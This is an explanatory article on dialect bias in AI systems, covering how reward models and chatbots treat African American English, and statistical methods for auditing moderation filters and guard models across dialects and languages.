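The size of this effect is uncertain because the AAE came from a program. AAE speakers had rated earlier output from the pronunciation program only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, and a reward model might give any odd text a lower score. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, the pattern disappeared. Nine reward models gave AAE significantly higher scores, six favoured standard English and two showed no clear preference. These texts were mostly tweets without prompts, which reward models do not normally score, so they don't settle the question either. Settling it would require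 real conversations in AAE, with answers rated by AAE speakers.

Reward models also cannot be the original source of the prejudice. According to Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*, Hofmann and colleagues found it in models including GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which were trained without reward models. Correcting the reward model could stop the last stage of training from adding to the bias, but would probably leave much of the bias the model learned from its pretraining corpus.

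### Whether a model should answer in the user's dialect

A builder can make a chatbot that understands a dialect without imitating it. A chatbot that understands "he be working nights" can give a correct answer in standard English. Mire and colleagues cite interviews in which AAE speakers described their frustration at having to switch to standard English to get voice assistants and chatbots to work properly. Better understanding would remove that burden, whatever dialect the system answers in.

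*Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of imitation. It took 100 ready-made dialogues between a user and an assistant, such as a doctor or teacher, and had three language models rewrite the assistant's lines in light, medium or heavy AAE. Twelve students who regularly used AAE rated the standard English version best on every quality and heavy AAE worst. The standard version's advantage was largest in trustworthiness and suitability for the role.

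The results were different when the chatbot spoke. Eight students rated versions with a synthetic African American voice, and the one that used standard wording did best overall. It scored higher than a standard American voice on measures such as ease of communication, similarity to the listener and willingness to use the chatbot. Light AAE in the same voice also raised ratings of warmth and similarity, but heavy AAE again scored poorly.

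These students may have disliked the quality of the imitation more than the idea. The heavy versions averaged more than three phonetic respellings per turn, and several raters said that the assistant, meant to be a middle-aged woman, sounded like a young man. The study also did not test whether people like a chatbot that matches their own dialect. The raters judged finished dialogues in which only the assistant's lines were rewritten, and in the spoken versions the user had a standard American voice. An assistant that introduces AAE into such a conversation could seem presumptuous even to people who would welcome it in reply to their own AAE.

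#### How well models imitate African American English

Poor imitation of dialect is a problem, at least in older models. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) had three models write life stories in the style of interviews with African Americans. They used a program to count grammatical features in these stories and compared the results with 272 real interviews with speakers of African American English.

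| Feature | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double negatives ("I don't never") | 514.9 | 188.5 | 231.4 | 22.6 |
| "Ain't" | 85.2 | 253.9 | 159.4 | 0.7 |
| Habitual "be" | 29.7 | 4.9 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| "Done" for a completed action | 11.4 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

*Occurrences per 10,000 sentences.*

Gemma and Llama overused "ain't", probably the best-known feature in the table, and underused the others, which is typical of caricature. GPT-4o mini avoided all four features. The balance was different in imitation tweets, where Llama used "ain't" 3.6 times as often as people did and GPT-4o mini used habitual "be" twice as often. The models also rarely used the features with the same subjects as human writers.

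The exact rates are less reliable than they look. Dunlap and McCoy report that their program was 99% accurate at detecting habitual "be". But people used habitual "be" in only about 0.3% of sentences, so a program that never detected it would be 99.7% accurate. The largest differences, such as those for double negatives, are less likely to come from detection errors.

The stories also contained stereotypes. In a sample of ten from each model, many narrators had absent fathers, grew up among gangs and poverty, or escaped through basketball or the army. Others described pride in Black history and mentoring younger people. The prompt told each model that it was African American, so the stereotypes may come from the stated race rather than the dialect. Either way, a builder who asks a model to "sound Black" can get an invented life story along with the grammar.

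Better training data might improve the grammar, though authentic AAE is scarce in pretraining corpora. Better data would not settle whether companies should imitate the dialect at all. Dunlap and McCoy are concerned that developers could profit from Black speech without credit or payment, and Mire and colleagues add that models that are better at AAE could help surveil its speakers.

#### What speakers want

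Surveys and interviews suggest that people want control over when a system uses their dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites one study in which Black users found a writing tool's corrections hurtful, and another in which they wanted to choose when a model uses that dialect. In *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (2024), a survey of 327 people, German dialect speakers preferred tools that accept dialect to tools that write it, and were especially interested in spoken input. Their views varied between groups, so a builder cannot assume that speakers of another dialect would agree.

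A reasonable default is for a chatbot to understand dialect, answer in clear standard language and not correct the user's wording. It can write in dialect when someone asks, but should not assume that someone wants it because of their race or a single "finna". Editing needs a different default, because the text belongs to the user. If someone asks for help with the spelling in "we was finna leave", the tool should not change the grammar, and should offer a standard version only if the user wants one.

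## Testing whether a system treats dialects equally

To test whether a finished filter, classifier or model treats dialects equally, a builder has to:

1. choose the groups to compare and the harm to look for
2. collect text from each group
3. have speakers of each dialect check the text and its labels
4. measure how often the system flags harmless text and misses harmful text in each group
5. estimate how much of the difference could be due to chance.

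### Choosing the groups and the harm

The harm depends on what the system does. A forum that deletes posts automatically can remove dialect writers' harmless posts or fail to protect them from abuse, so the builder needs to measure how often each error occurs in each dialect. For a corpus filter, the builder can compare the share of each dialect that the filter removes, then test how well the trained model performs on each one.

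A test can compare dialects or groups of people, but comparing by race may understate a dialect gap, since many African Americans tweet in standard English.

If a program infers which dialect group each text belongs to, its mistakes distort the comparison. Suppose a system wrongly flags 8% of harmless posts in a dialect and 4% of other harmless posts. If only a third of the "dialect" sample is really in the dialect, and the system treats the rest like any other posts, the measured rate will be 5.3%, and the gap will seem to be 1.3 percentage points instead of 4. But if the misclassified texts are song lyrics full of swearing, the gap may look too large. The dialect-alignment model carries this risk, especially on web pages.

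*De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) examines a similar problem, in which researchers know only the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. Weighting people by these probabilities can still give a biased estimate of the gap, but the paper derives a limit on that bias. With a small test set, having speakers label the dialect is simpler.

### Matched rewrites and natural samples

A matched pair expresses the same content in two dialects. If the content is the same, any difference in how the system treats the two versions must come from the wording. Natural samples are needed to measure how often the system makes mistakes on posts that people actually write, although a gap between dialects in these samples may come partly from what people discuss. An audit should ideally use natural posts to measure the problem and matched pairs to find out whether dialect causes it.

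Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, used matched pairs to test safety filters for image generators. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 image descriptions, 2,216 of them harmful, in five dialects of English. The table shows results for the open classifier NSFW-T and OpenAI's moderation service.

| Version | NSFW-T, harmless prompts flagged | NSFW-T, harmful prompts caught | OpenAI, harmful prompts caught |
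|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 71.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 88.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 76.1% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 74.1% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 69.4% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 73.2% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T flagged more of both the harmless and the harmful prompts in AAE, as if its threshold were lower for that dialect. OpenAI's service, by contrast, flagged less than 0.3% of harmless prompts in every version but missed more harmful ones in dialect. It also caught fewer harmful prompts in Bavarian than in standard German (24.1% against 31.9%), and fewer in Egyptian Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic (25.2% against 27.7%).

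To check whether the filters were reacting to unfamiliar text in general, the researchers added enough random typing errors to the standard prompts to move each prompt's embedding as far from the original as the dialect version's was. The errors hardly changed how many harmless prompts NSFW-T flagged, so unfamiliar spelling does not explain its response to AAE. For OpenAI's service, however, the errors accounted for 2.8 of the 4.6 points lost on Jamaican prompts.

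No native speaker checked the rewrites, and some of them changed the content. One AAE version describes an unmade bed as "all messed up", and another turns "exhausted" into "tired as hell". The harmless Chicano prompts had an average similarity of 0.61 to their originals, slightly above the 0.56 between different prompts from the same category. These rewrites, which resembled their originals least, also produced NSFW-T's largest increase in false positives. Kim and colleagues found little change in meaning when another model translated the prompts back, but they acknowledge that this does not replace the judgement of native speakers.

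Auditors can avoid inventing dialect by starting with real dialect text and rewriting it in standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* did this with tweets. It also translated the standard versions back into African American English (AAE), which provides a useful control. Llama 3.1 gave the original and standard versions the same sentiment label for 46.8% of tweets, but gave all three versions the same label for only 27.8%, so it often labelled two AAE versions of the same tweet differently. Without this control, an auditor could mistake an unstable model for one that reacts only to dialect.

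### Synthetic dialect and caricature

A program can produce matched pairs with much less work than people can. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-VALUE*, wrote 189 rules that rewrite standard English with the grammar of 50 varieties. One rule changes "He speaks English" to "He speak English". The rules come from eWAVE, an atlas in which linguists rated how common each grammatical feature is in each variety. The program always applies obligatory features, applies moderately common ones 60% of the time and rare ones 30%. A developer can convert an existing test into a dialect and compare the system's scores on the two versions, or switch on one feature at a time to find which ones cause errors.

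Native speakers judged 74 of the 92 individual rules in the main check to be more than 95% accurate. But they accepted only 82.7% of the questions the program rewrote in Chicano English and 66.1% of those in Indian English. Errors accumulate when a sentence contains many dialect features. If each rule works 95% of the time, a question changed by eight rules has only a 66% chance of being entirely right.

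RoBERTa, a small language model, scored 81.8 on questions in standard English and 76.1 on the synthetic Indian English versions. It scored 77.7 after speakers corrected those versions, so the errors had exaggerated the loss by 1.6 points. Even the corrected questions may not represent ordinary Indian English, because the speakers edited a program's sentences instead of writing their own.

Multi-VALUE also changes only grammar. Its AAE version can contain too many grammatical features and lack spellings such as "iont". This may help explain why Ziems and colleagues found that synthetic text overstated the difficulty of a dialect, while *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* warns that synthetic text tends to understate it. Whether the difficulty is overstated or understated probably depends on the dialect and the task.

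Using too many dialect features, or outdated ones, produces caricature. For *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026), linguists re-rated the features in the eWAVE atlas for their own national varieties of English. Their ratings matched the atlas for only 34% of features. An earlier system, in which a language model followed eWAVE, had produced "Thou have any tips" as Irish English, which Irish annotators considered archaic. Speakers preferred text from the paper's new system to the earlier system's in about 99% of comparisons. This large improvement does not show that the new text is as natural as human writing.

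A language model working without rules can also produce caricature. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans on average disagreed that a set of original tweets contained AAE features (a score of −0.57), but agreed that GPT's versions did (0.99). Model-written text can be more cheerful than real speech, which could make a toxicity filter tested on it look safer for dialect writers than it is. In the life stories that Dunlap and McCoy collected, GPT-4o mini's sentences had an average sentiment of 0.26 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.135 for real interviews.

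Speakers of the dialect should check whether anyone would write each test sentence, whether it means the same as its standard version, and whether it is harmful. They would probably have rejected the African American English instruction that Haq and Saldías used, which includes the garbled phrase "hit with a me a quick lil' one-sentence response". Synthetic dialect text also makes mockery easier, so users of Multi-VALUE have to agree not to use it for mockery or impersonation.

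### Counting both kinds of error

Suppose a developer tests a moderation system on 10,000 posts from each of two groups. In both groups, 5% of posts are abusive and the system catches 80% of them. It wrongly flags 4% of harmless posts in group A and 8% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts | 500 | 500 |
| Abusive posts caught | 400 | 400 |
| Harmless posts | 9,500 | 9,500 |
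| Harmless posts flagged | 380 | 760 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 51% | 34% |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Overall accuracy, at 95.2% for group A and 91.4% for group B, would not show that group B loses twice as many harmless posts, and reporting only misses would show no difference between the groups.

These figures are reliable only if the labels are accurate. If annotators who do not know group B's dialect mark half of the 760 wrongly flagged posts as abusive, the false positive rate for group B will appear to be 4.2%, and 67% of the flags on its posts will seem correct. An auditor using these labels would conclude that the system works at least as well for group B, so speakers of the dialect need to check the labels as well as the sentences.

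*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a group's false positive rate depends on its mix of cases, so the choice of posts also affects the comparison. If the builder added 9,500 greetings to group B's sample and the system flagged none of them, the group's false positive rate would fall to 4%, even though the system would still flag the same 760 harmless posts. The builder should sample both groups the same way and compare similar kinds of posts, such as replies with replies.

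### Why the measures conflict

When abuse is more common in one group's posts than in another's, a system generally cannot have the same false positive rate, miss rate and precision for both. Its builder can match any two of these, but the third will differ.

| Group and measures matched | Abuse caught | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 (80%) | 380 (4%) | 51% |
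| Group B, both error rates | 800 (80%) | 360 (4%) | 69% |
| Group B, miss rate and precision | 800 (80%) | 760 (8.4%) | 51% |
| Group B, false positive rate and precision | 379 (38%) | 360 (4%) | 51% |

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that connects these figures:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times (1-\text{miss rate})$$

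Here *p* is the share of a group's posts that are abusive. If precision and the miss rate are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must differ.

Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime. Journalists at ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high-risk. The program's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both findings could be true because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones.

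*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) explains that the conflict disappears if the groups have equal rates of abuse or if the system separates harmful from harmless posts perfectly. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that the conflict also applies to scores. When rates of abuse differ, an imperfect system cannot make a score such as 0.7 mean the same chance of abuse in both groups while also giving both groups the same average scores for harmless posts and for abusive posts.

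The builder therefore has to decide which error does more harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal miss rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to further review, while equal false positive rates may matter most for a decision to detain someone. By the same reasoning, a system that deletes posts automatically should have similar false positive rates across dialects. If the system only sends posts to human reviewers, missed abuse may matter more, provided the reviewers understand the dialect.

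The conflict does not justify every gap. In the original example, both groups had the same rate of abuse, so the equation did not require group B to lose twice as many harmless posts. A builder who attributes a gap to more abuse in one dialect needs evidence from labels that speakers of that dialect have checked.

### Measuring uncertainty

In that example, the gap in false positive rates is four points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.3 to 4.7. With only 100 harmless posts per group, the interval would run from about −2.6 to 10.6, so the system might be no worse for group B. Miss rates are less certain because abuse is rare. Even with 10,000 posts per group, the estimate that the system catches 80% of abuse could be off by about 3.5 points. Adding more abusive posts to the test would help, but the builder should still calculate precision from the natural mix of posts.

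For matched pairs, Kim and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs where the system's decision changed:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If the system flags only the dialect version in 60 pairs (*b*) and only the standard version in 20 (*c*), the result is 20. If dialect made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time.

#### Comparing many groups

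Audits that compare many dialects often report the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. Sabadin and colleagues warn that the measured gap overstates the true one on average, even when the system serves every group equally. Suppose a system wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts in each of ten dialects. If the builder tests 100 such posts per dialect, some samples will contain more errors by chance, and the expected gap between the highest and lowest rates is 9.2 percentage points. With 400 posts per dialect, it is still 4.6 points.

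The bootstrap is a common way to estimate uncertainty in the gap between the highest and lowest group rates. The builder repeatedly draws random samples from the test results, with replacement, and calculates the gap in each one. The middle 95% of those gaps form the interval. But the gap can never be negative, so when the true gap is zero, random variation makes the measured gap larger than zero on average. The interval should include the true gap 95% of the time. In simulations with ten groups, it never did when the true gap was zero, and did so only 64% to 76% of the time when the true gap was ten points.

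Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, had described the same problem for fairness audits in general. They recommend measuring the variance of the error rates across all the groups, which is easier to correct:

$$\text{expected variance} = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

*K* is the number of groups, and σ² is the sampling variance in each one. In the example with ten dialects and 100 posts each, the true variance is zero and σ² is 0.0009. Chance alone will therefore typically spread the rates by about three percentage points (the square root of 0.0009). The basic correction subtracts the average σ². Lum and colleagues make a second correction for the random variation that the bootstrap adds. On a real dataset, differences that had seemed statistically significant no longer were after correction.

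Sabadin and colleagues instead recommend a permutation test. The builder shuffles the results among the groups thousands of times, keeping each group's size the same, and calculates the gap each time. This shows how large a gap to expect by chance if the system serves all groups equally. They also calculate that, with a normal error rate of 10%, about 200 cases per group give an 80% chance of detecting one group whose error rate is ten points higher. Detecting a five-point difference takes about 800 per group. These sample sizes apply separately to harmless and harmful cases.

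### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues applied this approach to five open systems (a word list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models), using test cases from HateCheck and Multilingual HateCheck. The harmless cases resembled hate speech, and the hateful ones contained no slurs or swear words.

The researchers measured how well each system ranked hateful cases above harmless ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They compared these scores with the accuracy of native-speaking annotators, averaged over hateful and harmless cases. Some of the results for the guard models follow.

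| Language | Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | Native annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| German | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| French | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

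Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 performed reliably worse than the annotators. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the annotators had called 55% of the harmless cases hateful. These exceptions therefore reflect disputed test cases more than good performance.

The more capable guard models were much better in nine languages but hardly better in Arabic or Hindi, so the difference between their best and worst languages grew from about 0.2 for the smallest model to about 0.3 for the other two. The evidence that inequality grows with capability is weaker for the errors users would experience. The gap in missed hate rose from 57.1 points in the small Qwen3Guard to 68.6 in the large one, but was only 39.3 in PolyGuard. The two versions of Qwen3Guard are the fairer comparison because PolyGuard is a different kind of model.

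The Hindi results show why an audit needs both error rates. The word list flagged no harmless Hindi cases but missed all the hateful ones. Its Hindi words were in Devanagari script, while the test used Latin letters, as many people do online. The three guard models also flagged fewer harmless cases and missed more hate in Hindi than in any other language. PolyGuard made both errors often in Arabic, where it flagged 69.0% of harmless cases, its highest rate, and missed 15.9% of hateful ones, its second-highest.

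These error rates do not predict performance on an ordinary forum, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases and used chatbot guard models outside their intended task. The cases also differed between languages, and the test did not compare dialects within a language. A builder could use the same procedure for AAE, but would need new cases that AAE speakers had written or checked.

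Sabadin and colleagues argue that systems should judge a message by what it does, such as asking a child to keep a secret, rather than by its vocabulary. They did not test this remedy, because suitable test cases for grooming, coercion and scams do not yet exist. They also have a commercial interest in it, since Sabadin and Harding help run Tuteliq, an online safety company that develops such systems, and Kingston advises it. The paper declares these ties and does not evaluate any of the company's products. Sabadin and colleagues have released their code and each system's outputs for others to check.
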